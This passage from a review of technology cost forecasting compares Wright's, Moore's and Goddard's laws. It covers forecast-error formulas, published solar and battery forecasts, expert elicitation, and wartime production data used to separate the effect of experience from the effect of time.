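The sample contains too many successes. As Lafond and colleagues point out, the database comes from experience curves published by other researchers, which are not a representative sample of products. The requirement of ten unbroken years also excludes anything that failed early. Alberth acknowledged the same bias in his own data. This bias probably makes costs look more certain to fall, and forecasts more accurate, than they would be for a technology that is new today. It may also make the two laws look more alike, because the sample includes few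 failed products. When a product fails, its output dwindles and the laws give different forecasts, as they do for a closed factory.

Unit cost also ignores quality. A transistor in a modern chip performs quite differently from an early one sold separately, but both count as one transistor. Nagy and colleagues argue that such a crude measure only makes forecasting harder, so the regularities they found are all the more surprising. This is convincing if quality changes irregularly, but if it improves steadily, cost can still follow a regular trend that understates progress. For the gas plants in his sample, Alberth used the cost of electricity instead of the cost of building the plant, because buyers often paid more for a plant that used less fuel. Ignoring quality should affect all the formulas in much the same way, so it matters more for the estimated rates of progress than for the formulas'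 ranking.

Yearly output rarely fell by much in any of the 62 series. This mainly limits the test of Goddard's formula, which differs most from Wright's law when output declines for a long time. The formula's respectable performance at long horizons shows only that it works for growing industries. The authors acknowledged a similar limit on their main comparison, because their database had too few examples of output that didn't grow exponentially to separate Wright's law from Moore's. They still expected Moore's law to do worse over longer periods, because information technologies have improved faster than exponentially.

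The use of true future output favors Wright's law, because a forecaster in 1970 doesn't know how much an industry will have produced by 1980. Future output can also reflect the future price, since people buy more when a product gets cheaper. If the price drops unexpectedly and sales rise, a Wright forecast based on the true sales will be lower too, even if experience has no effect on cost. Wright's narrow lead in this test is therefore probably larger than it would be in real forecasts.

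Mistakes about output can be large. According to a 2004 study of solar power cited by Alberth, earlier experience-curve forecasts failed partly because forecasters assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue. If a forecaster expects experience to grow by 50% a year for ten years and it grows by only 20%, the true cost will be 2.3 times the forecast, even with the correct exponent of 0.38. Nagy and colleagues forecast the price of solar electricity using Moore's law, which doesn't require a forecast of output.

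## 2015 to 2026: how large the forecast errors are and how published forecasts fared

The 2013 hindcasts measured the errors in cost forecasts but didn't explain why those errors grew as fast as they did. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived the size of the error from a product's price record. A forecaster can use their formula to put a range around a new forecast.

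### Shocks that last

Nagy and colleagues had fitted a trend line to past prices and forecast that each price would return to its line. Farmer and Lafond instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln C(t) = ln C(t − 1) − m + shock

In the random-walk model, log cost falls each year by the Moore rate m, plus or minus a random shock with standard deviation K. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year until a shortage pushes its price 20% above the trend. The price then resumes its 10% yearly fall from the higher level and stays 20% above the old trend line until another shock moves it. A forecaster who relies on the old line would wrongly expect the price to drop back to it the next year.

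Each forecast started from the latest price and applied the average yearly change so far. The yearly changes add up to the total change, so their average depends only on the first and last prices in the record. On average, this method was more accurate than a trend line, especially for forecasts only a few years ahead.

A forecast of this kind can go wrong in two ways. One is that new shocks arrive. Over a horizon of τ years there are τ of them, each with variance K², so together they contribute τK². The other is that the forecaster has misjudged the trend. An average of n yearly changes has variance K²/n. The forecaster repeats the same mistake for every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large, with a variance of τ²K²/n. Adding the two gives

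expected squared error = K²·(τ + τ²/n)

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record (τ = n). At shorter horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data can reduce that part. Misjudging the trend causes most of the error at longer horizons.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured K at 0.153. When a forecast is based on five yearly changes, the standard deviation of its error ten years ahead is 0.153·√(10 + 20), or 0.84 in the logarithm, which is a factor of about 2.3. With 40 yearly changes, it is 0.153·√(10 + 2.5), or 0.54, a factor of about 1.7. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than one standard deviation.

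| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 40 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.6 | factor of 2.3 |

A long record hardly helps with next year's price. Over 20 years, however, it halves the factor by which the forecast typically misses.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

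Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They fitted each forecast to the five most recent yearly changes and made every forecast the records allowed at horizons of up to 20 years, 6,391 in total. They chose this small sample to get many forecasts, even if each was less accurate. To compare errors across technologies as different as milk and memory chips, they divided each error by the K estimated from the same five changes.

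Forecasts that overlap in time tend to share errors, so the researchers simulated many datasets with the same products and number of years, in which prices followed a random walk. They ran the same hindcasts on the simulated data and checked whether the errors from the real data fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but they were too large. Squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each shock carry over into the next year:

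change in log cost = −m + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1)

If θ is 0.63 and the price drops unexpectedly by 10% in one year, it tends to drop by roughly a further 6% beyond the trend in the next. Some carry-over is likely just from the way people record prices, since a yearly figure is usually an average over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighboring changes resemble each other. For long records and long horizons, the carry-over multiplies the expected squared error by

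(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

which is about 1.9 when θ is 0.63. The typical ten-year error for solar modules, with 40 yearly changes, then rises from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.1.

Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the simulated errors match the real ones at almost every horizon. When they estimated θ directly from the price records, the average was only about 0.25, and with that value the simulated errors were still too small. So the fitted θ is partly a correction factor, and it probably compensates for other problems, such as trends that change. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether their model was correctly specified. Still, the single value fits 20 horizons at once, which was far from guaranteed.

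Lengthening the records from 4 yearly changes to 16 shrank the errors roughly as the formula predicts. If rates of progress drifted a lot over time, old data would be misleading and longer records wouldn't have helped this much. At long horizons, costs fell slightly less than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant for horizons up to 11 years.

The choice of technologies makes these results look better. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They judged this on each technology's whole record, so a forecaster with six years of prices could not have known which ones would pass. The formula therefore gives the error for a technology that keeps improving, and leaves out much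 of the risk that a technology will stop improving.

Among the 53 that passed, those that improved fastest were also the least predictable. A straight-line fit gives K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76·m, so a product with a Moore rate of 0.05 has yearly shocks of about 0.06, and one with a rate of 0.5 has shocks of about 0.4. The researchers suggested this may reflect a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment, but they knew of no reason to expect it in advance.

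### The same formula for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues then did the same for Wright's law. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log experience, so shocks persist in this model too. The older method regresses the level of cost on the level of experience. For about half of their 51 products, it showed signs of a spurious correlation, the kind that appears between any two series that both drift steadily.

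The expected squared error of a Wright forecast, given the true future growth of experience, is

J²·(τ + (τ²/n)·g₂²/(g₁² + σ_x²))

J, the counterpart of K, is the typical yearly deviation from Wright's law. The average growth rate of experience is g₁ in the past, with variance σ_x², and g₂ over the forecast. If experience grows at the same constant rate throughout, the fraction is 1 and the formula is the same as for Moore's law.

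Uneven past growth makes the fraction smaller. If experience grows by 5% one year and 60% the next, a forecaster can see whether cost falls much more in the second year, and so estimate the exponent w more precisely. If it grows by 30% every year, the forecaster learns only the product of w and g. This is why Wright's law can have a clear advantage only where the growth of experience fluctuates. The formula assumes that Wright's law is true, so it shows how large the advantage would be but not whether it exists.

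If experience grows twice as fast during the forecast as it did in the past, the error from a misjudged exponent doubles. Wright's law can account for a change in growth, which Moore's law ignores, but its forecasts are least certain when growth changes.

In the hindcasts, the slight lead of Wright's law was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The table shows how much the products differ. The last column uses Moore's law with 40 yearly changes, without correcting for carry-over.

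| Product | Growth of experience, g | Learning rate | Typical yearly shock, Moore (K) | Typical yearly shock, Wright (J) | Typical error ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.007 | 83% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 8% |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 5% | 0.047 | 0.050 | 18% |
| Solar modules | 0.318 | 23% | 0.153 | 0.145 | factor of 1.7 |
| Transistors | 0.582 | 45% | 0.240 | 0.226 | factor of 2.3 |
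| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.634 | 38% | 0.383 | 0.380 | factor of 3.9 |

Milk has by far the highest learning rate in the table, an 83% fall in price per doubling of experience, but the number is almost meaningless because nobody has observed a doubling. Experience grows by about 0.7% a year, so it takes about a century to double, and the record covers 78 years. Milk got about 2% cheaper per year, and dividing that rate by the smaller growth rate of experience gives a huge exponent. The exponent is high partly because of how Lafond and colleagues estimated output before the records began, which makes experience grow more slowly. The forecast is still good because milk's price hardly fluctuates.

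Cumulative production of DRAM and transistors doubled about every 13 to 14 months, so their learning rates are estimated from dozens of doublings. Forecasts of their cost are still poor because their prices swing so much from year to year. Wright's law and Moore's law explain these swings about equally badly.

Wind turbines come closest to the conditions that should favor Wright's law, because the growth of their experience varied by almost as much as its average. The fraction in the formula is 0.53, and its square root is 0.73, so uneven growth cuts the error from a misjudged trend by about a quarter. But Wright's law also leaves slightly larger yearly shocks than Moore's law. With 18 yearly changes on record, the two effects roughly cancel, and the typical ten-year error is about 20% under both laws.

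The results for the other products with very uneven growth are also inconclusive. Wright's law explains the price changes of titanium sponge, the raw form of titanium metal, much better than Moore's law, with yearly shocks of 0.075 instead of 0.099. The two laws do equally well for magnesium, and Moore's law does better for laser diodes and polystyrene. If experience were what lowered costs, and did so within a year, Wright's law should do better in most of these cases.

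### Solar forecasts and solar costs

All of these tests used past data. Solar power is the best case for checking forecasts that researchers published before the outcome was known.

Nagy and colleagues had published such a forecast in 2013. They applied Moore's law to prices from 1977 to 2009 and forecast that electricity from residential solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These figures exclude storage. The ranges show the size of a typical forecast error, not confidence limits, so an outcome outside them would not have been very surprising.

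A rough calculation puts the outcome inside the range of 3 to 12 cents. Farmer and Lafond cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of 17.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar electricity worldwide in 2013. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that solar costs fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, 17.7 cents in 2013 would have fallen to 5.7 cents by 2020. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two-thirds of the residential cost, so if the IEA's figure describes large plants, the residential figure would be 8.5 cents. The calculation mixes sources and price years, so it can't show whether 6 cents was slightly too high or too low.

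The forecast probably benefited from the older method. Solar prices had risen in the years before 2009 because materials became more expensive, and the trend line put the first forecast well below the latest price. A random walk would have started from the high price and carried the increase into every later year. The random walk is better on average, but here the materials shortage was temporary, and costs then fell faster than the long-run 10% a year.

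Even so, the unusually fast decline of the 2010s was an ordinary forecast error by the standards of solar's own history. A fall of 15% a year is 0.163 in logarithms, compared with a long-run rate of 0.10, so the gap after ten years is about 0.6. The error formula gives a typical ten-year error of about 0.7, using the parameters Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules and including the carry-over. This check is only approximate, because the parameters describe modules and were estimated from data that include a few years of the decade itself.

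The models that inform climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modeling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year, which left 20% of the original cost after a decade, compared with the 77% that a 2.6% annual decline would have left.

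Many of these models contain Wright's law, so the law itself can't be the main reason they were wrong. In a model that chooses the cheapest energy system with perfect foresight, falling costs lead to more installation, which lowers costs further, and without limits the model installs panels faster than anyone could build them. Modelers therefore cap the rate of installation or set a floor below which the cost can't fall. Solar costs have since fallen below many of these floors. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for cost floors and used none. The modeling teams publish projections of what would happen under given policies, not forecasts. But the projections that Way and colleagues compared with observed electricity costs came from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation, and these too were well above the costs that followed.

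Way and colleagues applied the Wright's law formula to past data for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. For the first three, most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolyzers, which had a short and erratic record, were less accurate, but the ranges were wide enough to reflect this. All these tests used the amounts that people actually installed in later years.

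The ranges also depend on the carry-over from year to year. Way and colleagues used 0.19, an average over many products taken from Lafond and colleagues, who also found that values around 0.4 often fitted the forecast errors better. Using 0.4 would make the ranges about 11% wider on a logarithmic scale, a small change because they are already very wide. For example, if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

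Over such a long period, the choice of law could matter. Use of a technology usually follows an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and more slowly once the market fills up. Under Wright's law, costs then also fall more slowly, while under Moore's law they keep falling at the same rate. Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress does not slow when a market fills up, which would favor Moore's law. They repeated their whole analysis with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions, except that a fast transition saves even more.

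Wide ranges can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond forecast from 2013, when a solar module cost $0.82 per watt. Their parameters give a median of about $0.15 in 2030, and they gave modules about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. They also imagined a rival technology that starts at a third of solar's price and never gets cheaper. Solar needs about 11 years (ln 3/0.10) to have an even chance of being cheaper than the rival. After 17 years its chance is only about 72%, even if the rival's price never fluctuates.

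### Expert judgment

The usual alternative to a cost law is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared the two approaches for six energy technologies. They took experts' past estimates, made forecasts from the same years with Wright's law and Moore's law, and checked both sets against costs in 2019. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' medians were closer to it.

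Overconfidence is probably part of the reason. When Meng and colleagues made new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find overconfidence, with outcomes falling outside the stated range too often.

Every method, including both laws, underestimated progress for almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, society and markets. If that is right, the errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because the same policies pushed down several costs at once. Laura Díaz Anadón, one of the researchers, similarly cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they had studied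 one period and a group of correlated technologies. Forecasts for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies slightly overestimated progress at long horizons, so cost laws are not generally too pessimistic.

Social pressure may also discourage experts from forecasting steep cost declines. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz (*is solar power getting cheaper*, 2021) that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall within ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much in that time. A fall of 15% a year for ten years comes to almost exactly 80%. Gambhir also thought prices might hit floors, and solar prices did rise in early 2021, when polysilicon, the material used in most panels, became much more expensive.

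Experts are sometimes too optimistic as well. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. A forecaster who extended the past trends would have correctly predicted that solar power would keep getting cheaper and nuclear power more expensive.

Experts may do better when asked to rate how complex each component of a technology is and how much of it must be customized for each site. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 study, describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They collected such ratings from experts and used technologies with known records to convert them into a range of learning rates. For solar power, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight to make heat, the resulting cost ranges overlapped the actual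 costs by 83 to 100%. The method could help with new technologies, which have no price history for estimating K or w.

### Batteries

Battery price forecasts have been too pessimistic by decades. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. A curve through them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour for a battery pack in 2050, but market prices had fallen to about that level in 2024. The forecasts varied widely, and the curve explains only about half of the variation, but a 26-year error is hard to attribute to scatter. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) likewise concludes that many projections for solar power and batteries remain too pessimistic.

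The truck study recommends Wright's law instead. It gives a learning rate of 28% for batteries and production growth of 60% a year, and both curves fit the data almost perfectly. Because production grew so steadily, the near-perfect fit is no evidence for Wright's law over Moore's.

The study uses the two trends to project a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but extending both from $100 in 2024 gives about 30 cents. A learning rate of 28% means w = 0.474, and growth of 60% a year means g = 0.470, so Sahal's identity gives a Moore rate of 0.223, or a price fall of 20% a year. The price would reach $27 after four doublings of experience, or about six years at this growth rate. A price of $27 in 2050 therefore requires production growth to slow sharply or the learning rate to drop.

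Growth must surely slow at some point, since 60% a year for 26 years would multiply production by about 200,000. The 2050 forecast therefore depends far more on when growth slows than on whether the learning rate is 25% or 30%. After four doublings, the price is $32 at a learning rate of 25% and $24 at 30%. After eight doublings at 28%, it is about $7.

### Forecasts for rockets and electrolyzers

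*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to the cost of sending cargo into orbit. It assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average from 2010 to 2025. The cost per kilogram then falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. The study justifies using Wright's law by citing earlier forecasting tests, but the law's lead in those tests was slight, and the tests used actual future output, which is unknown here. If experience doubles only half as many times by 2040 as the study assumes, Wright's law gives a cost of about $1,070 instead of $300, whatever the exponent. The researchers tried faster and slower growth for this reason.

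A forecaster must also decide whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolyzers, which come in several types. Their total cost includes the core unit, the supporting equipment and the construction work. One can assume that every installation in the world makes all types cheaper, or that each type, region or component has its own experience. The study found that these assumptions can lead to very different costs even with the same learning rate. Suppose a new type accounts for 1% of all electrolyzers built so far, and its makers then build as many electrolyzers as the whole world had built before. If all types share their experience, that experience has doubled once. If only the new type's own production counts, its experience has grown about a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, the cost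 falls to 80% of its starting level under the first assumption and to 23% under the second.

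## 2009 to 2022: separating the effect of experience from the effect of time

Wright's law can forecast a product's cost well even if making the product does nothing to lower its cost, as long as output and cost keep moving together as they did before. A government that buys solar panels to make them cheaper relies on the stronger claim that the purchases themselves lower the cost. The hindcasts couldn't test that claim, because in most of their data output grew steadily while cost fell steadily, and any two such trends fit Wright's law.

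### Nordhaus's argument

Nordhaus's formula, which combines experience with a time trend, forecast badly in the hindcasts, but it shows most simply what a fitted experience curve leaves out. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, was concerned with energy and climate models that use experience curves to let technology respond to policy. In his formula, the logarithm of cost falls each year by

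m = h + w·g

Here h is the autonomous trend, the rate at which cost would fall without any new experience. It could come from materials developed for other industries, for example, or from advances in basic science. A researcher who leaves out h and fits Wright's law divides the whole fall in cost by the growth of experience. The result is

fitted exponent = m/g = w + h/g

The fitted exponent is too high whenever h is positive, and the error is largest for products whose output grows slowly. Milk is probably an example. If its true learning rate were a typical 20%, an autonomous trend of about 1.6% a year would produce the fitted rate of 83%.

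Lower prices also raise demand, so some of the growth in experience is a result of the falling cost. If price equals unit cost, experience grows at the rate

g = d + ε·m

where d is the rate at which demand would grow at constant prices, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, so w is 0, and that cost falls by h = 0.05 a year for other reasons. Demand would grow by d = 0.05 a year at constant prices, and the elasticity is 1. Experience then grows by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 a year. The fitted exponent is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29%. This fitted rate is higher than that of solar modules, even though experience has no effect on cost in this example.

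The two equations can be solved together:

m = (h + w·d)/(1 − w·ε)

g = (d + ε·h)/(1 − w·ε)

The denominator comes from a feedback loop where a lower cost raises sales and the extra experience lowers the cost again. The solution holds only if w·ε is below 1, because otherwise the loop has no steady rate of growth.

Three industries can have the same record of cost and experience even though their progress has different causes. In each row of the table, the elasticity is 1 and demand at first grows by d = 0.05 a year. Cost falls by 0.05 a year and experience grows by 0.10 a year in all three, so each has a fitted learning rate of 29%. A government then starts to buy the product, which raises d to 0.15. The last three columns show what happens once experience has settled at its new growth rate, with cost starting at 100.

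| True exponent, w | Autonomous trend, h | New growth of experience | New yearly fall in cost | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 22 |

Without the government's purchases, cost would have fallen to 61 in every row. The purchases do not lower the final cost in the first industry, but they cut it by almost two-thirds in the last. The government could not have determined which industry it was dealing with by analysing the earlier record, however long that record was.

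### Why adding a time trend is not enough

Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by adding a time trend to the regression, but experience usually grows so smoothly that it is almost a time trend itself. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe how unstable the results can be. When Nordhaus estimated exponents with and without a time trend, some changed by more than a factor of ten, and many were far outside the plausible range of 0 to 0.5. A 2006 study of renewable energy found a much smaller effect of experience when it included a time trend. In a study of defects at a car plant, time and experience had opposite signs in weekly data but not in the larger set of daily data.

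Longer records would make such estimates more stable, but they wouldn't remove the effect of prices on demand. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson demonstrated this with a simulation in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, and lower prices raised demand. In regressions on the simulated data, experience still appeared to lower cost.

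A rough calculation shows how large such a false effect can be, even in a regression that includes a time trend. Suppose cost again falls for reasons unrelated to experience, but by a varying amount, with independent yearly shocks of variance σ². Sales respond to these shocks with elasticity ε and also have demand shocks of their own, with variance σ_v². An unexpected drop in price raises that year's sales, and so experience grows a little faster in the same year that cost falls faster. With ρ = e^(−g) as the smoothing factor for cumulative output, a regression of yearly cost changes on yearly experience changes finds

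false exponent = (1 + ρ)·ε·σ²/(ε²·σ² + σ_v²)

When g = 0.10 and the elasticity is 1, demand shocks three times as large as the price shocks produce a false exponent of 0.19, or a learning rate of 12%. If the shocks are equally large, the false learning rate is 48%. The approximation holds for small shocks. The time trend removes h from the estimate, but not buyers' response to unexpected price changes.

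### Progress without sales

One way around the problem is to look for progress where there is little or no production. Lafond and colleagues report that Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied technologies before they went on sale and found that many had already improved considerably. If experience means units sold, Wright's law can't explain this progress, because nothing had been sold. The law might still apply if experience includes prototypes and laboratory samples, but nobody normally counts those. The finding is good evidence that h is not zero early in a technology's life, but we can infer little from it about what happens after mass production begins. The records of information technologies that improved faster than exponentially don't help with this later period, because they contain no output data.

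Psychologists have better evidence about individuals. In experiments on tasks such as reading inverted text, people get faster with practice. The experimenter decides how often each person repeats the task, so the improvement can't have caused the practice. For an industry, the equivalent would be a buyer who orders large and changing quantities without much regard to price.

### Demand set by a war

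The United States government was such a buyer in the Second World War. Defense spending increased almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the size of orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed in battle. In 1940, price was one of the government's criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942, the War Production Board used three criteria that didn't include price: fast delivery, which came first, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. A review board appointed in 1943 wrote that the criterion was victory rather than low costs.

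Lafond and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, a historical event that varies a cause much as an experimenter would. It helps with both of Nordhaus's problems. Military demand hardly depended on price, so ε was close to zero and falling costs didn't generate much experience. Orders rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, so experience didn't grow exponentially and was easier to distinguish from time.

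Price still had some influence on demand. The military could favor the cheaper of two similar airplanes, and a firm that performed well could expect more orders. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that this was a serious problem for estimating learning at aircraft plants. The number of bombers or fighters the country built depended on strategy, but the military steered orders for each type to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. The usual learning regressions showed that productivity at these plants had often begun to rise before the output that was supposed to have raised it. The assumption that demand was independent of cost is therefore safer for whole categories of equipment than for single plants.

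### Ford's armored car

The M-20, an armored car made by Ford, shows why falling output is useful for separating the effect of experience from the effect of time. Production began in May 1943 and peaked in September at 400 cars a month. It had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and later recovered only partly. Labor hours per car still fell more or less continuously.

Under Goddard's formula, hours should have risen when monthly output dropped. Instead, the M-20's hours form a roughly straight line against cumulative output on logarithmic axes, as Wright's law predicts. But time also passed after September 1943, and 26 months of data on one vehicle can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without more production experience.

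### Three sets of wartime data

Lafond and colleagues therefore combined three sets of records covering many products. The first has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, five for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. The researchers found the Ford records in the company's archive. The second set has monthly output for 523 military products of all kinds, but only two unit costs for each, one from early in the war and one from late. The costs come from a formerly secret handbook that Diana Greenwald, one of the researchers, found in the National Archives. The third set has monthly indices of contract prices in ten categories, from January 1942 to August 1945. The categories overlap because they include the whole War Department as well as its branches.

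None of these records begins with the first unit made, and the usual method for estimating earlier output assumes exponential growth. The researchers instead used historical statistics for broad categories of product. American manufacturers had built around 60,000 airplanes before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that prior experience with each aircraft model equaled 20% of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with 680 units, they added 136. This method counts some experience with older models toward each new one. They made no such correction for the labor data.

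Their main regression explains the monthly fall in the logarithm of cost by the growth of experience, with a constant for the autonomous trend:

fall in log cost = h + w·(growth of log experience) + noise

All products in a data set share the same h and w. Other versions added growth in monthly output to test for economies of scale. For contract prices, the researchers used seven branches. They left out the Quartermaster Corps, which supplied common goods such as clothing and whose prices had risen. The table gives monthly rates as changes in the logarithm, multiplied by 100.

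| Data | Fall in cost | Growth of experience | Exponent, w | Learning rate | Autonomous trend, h | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 6.6 | 20.1 | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4 | 54% |

For labor hours, experience grew by 20.1 a month. Multiplied by the exponent of 0.217, this accounts for 4.4 of the monthly fall. The remaining 2.2, a third of the total, is the autonomous trend. In the other two sets, time accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall. The researchers therefore concluded that experience and time contributed about equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the contributions as "in roughly similar proportions".

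An ordinary experience curve would have overstated the effect of experience. When the researchers fitted the level of labor hours to experience alone, they got an exponent of 0.326, which implies a fall of almost exactly 20% per doubling of experience, as in the old aircraft rule. Using monthly changes instead of levels lowered the exponent to 0.253, and adding a time trend lowered it to 0.217. The time trend also cut the exponent for unit costs from 0.098 to 0.055 and for contract prices from 0.189 to 0.106. Once the regression included experience and time, monthly output had almost no effect on cost in any of the datasets, which counts against Goddard's view that scale is what matters.

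### How firm the split is

The evidence is strongest for labor hours, where the estimates for both experience and time are highly significant. For unit costs, both are significant in the main regression, but neither is in a second version that compares average growth rates across products. For contract prices, neither reaches the usual 5% level, partly because there are only seven series. The correlation between experience and time was 81% for labor hours and 86% for contract prices. That is lower than in most industries, where it often exceeds 90%, but still high enough to make the estimates of their separate effects imprecise.

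The data with the most precise estimates are also the most exposed to reverse causation. Most of the labor series come from individual aircraft plants, where Ilzetzki found that rising productivity attracted orders. This may partly explain why experience is estimated to account for two-thirds of the improvement there but less than half in the other two datasets. The difference could also be real, since aircraft were improving quickly and those datasets cover a much wider range of products.

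The time trend in the labor data is also suspiciously large. At 2.2% a month, labor hours would have fallen by 23% a year without any new experience. No economy makes progress at that rate in peacetime. The trend must include things particular to the war, such as new machinery, which reduces labor hours more than total cost. Research spending, which grew fast during the war, may also have contributed, but Lafond and colleagues found no monthly figures for individual products. If research lowered costs, the estimates for both experience and time are probably too high, because research grew along with both. They doubted that this mattered much, since military research was often aimed at better weapons, which could cost more per unit.

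They also varied their assumptions about experience from before the war. Higher or lower starting values often increased the share attributed to time rather than experience, but that share stayed below about 70% unless the assumptions were implausible. Letting old experience lose its value over the years had a similar, smaller effect. In a harder test, they gave each product its own time trend. The labor results hardly changed, but the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, with a margin of error so wide that the original estimate could still have been right.

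The estimated effect of experience varied widely between products. Separate regressions for the 118 labor series with at least ten values gave scattered exponents, partly because learning differed between products and partly because the series are short. Among the contract prices, adding a time trend hardly changed the estimates for weapons and ammunition or for transport equipment. For medical and chemical supplies, it reversed the sign, so that more experience seemed to raise prices.

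Because of these differences, Lafond and colleagues advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen with experience before they try to lower it by buying more. This is hard to check because a single product's peacetime record has the same flaws that made a natural experiment necessary. The record can identify poor candidates for such a policy, whose costs have shown no link to experience, but even when the link is strong, the price may have fallen for other reasons.

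The war is also an unusual setting because factories mass-produced fixed designs, and the military often made changes afterwards in separate modification centers. An airplane of a given model therefore stayed much the same, which makes wartime costs easier to compare over time. But solar modules and computer chips became cheaper largely through a succession of new designs, so the wartime exponents may not apply to them.

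### The Flying Fortress again

The B-17 bomber is the best-known exception to the wartime pattern. Its labor hours per plane rose again after Boeing cut production, which Mishina took as evidence that cumulative output is the wrong measure of experience.

Mishina compared three measures: elapsed time, cumulative output, and the plant's record monthly output to date. Each regression also controlled for current output and capital per labor hour. The first two measures rise every month, so neither could explain why hours stopped falling, but the third stays constant when production is cut back. Elapsed time fitted the data slightly better overall, but its errors and those of cumulative output followed clear patterns from month to month. Mishina preferred record output because its errors looked random. When he put cumulative output and record output into the same regression, the exponent was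 0.444 for record output and only 0.052 for cumulative output, too small to distinguish from zero.

He called this learning by stretching. Boeing had equipped its Seattle plant to build 75 airplanes a month, and at its peak in March 1944 the plant built 362. Almost all of the new buildings and machinery were in place by the end of 1942. The workforce had stopped growing by then as well, and inexperienced workers had replaced many of the skilled ones, so neither new machines nor more experienced workers can explain most of the improvement. But the average time an airplane took to pass through the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

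The plant had run out of floor space, so it could only build more airplanes by finishing each one sooner. Managers split the work into smaller subassemblies that more people could work on at once. Better templates and procedures produced parts that fitted the first time, so assembly workers did not have to correct them. Purchasing and production control grew from small offices into large departments that kept parts arriving on time. In Mishina's account, these changes happened because the plant had to exceed its previous record, and building the same number of airplanes again would have taught the managers little.

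Mishina's explanation of the mechanism is convincing, but his statistical case against cumulative output is weaker. While production was expanding, cumulative output and the output record both rose almost in step with monthly output, with correlations of 0.966 and 0.996, so the evidence for distinguishing the two measures comes mainly from the nine months after the peak. During those months, Boeing was converting the plant to build the larger B-29. Mishina concedes that confusion from the conversion could have hidden some continued learning, though he attributes the rise in hours to the smaller scale of production. Hours also kept falling for five months after output peaked, which the output record can't explain because it stayed at 362.

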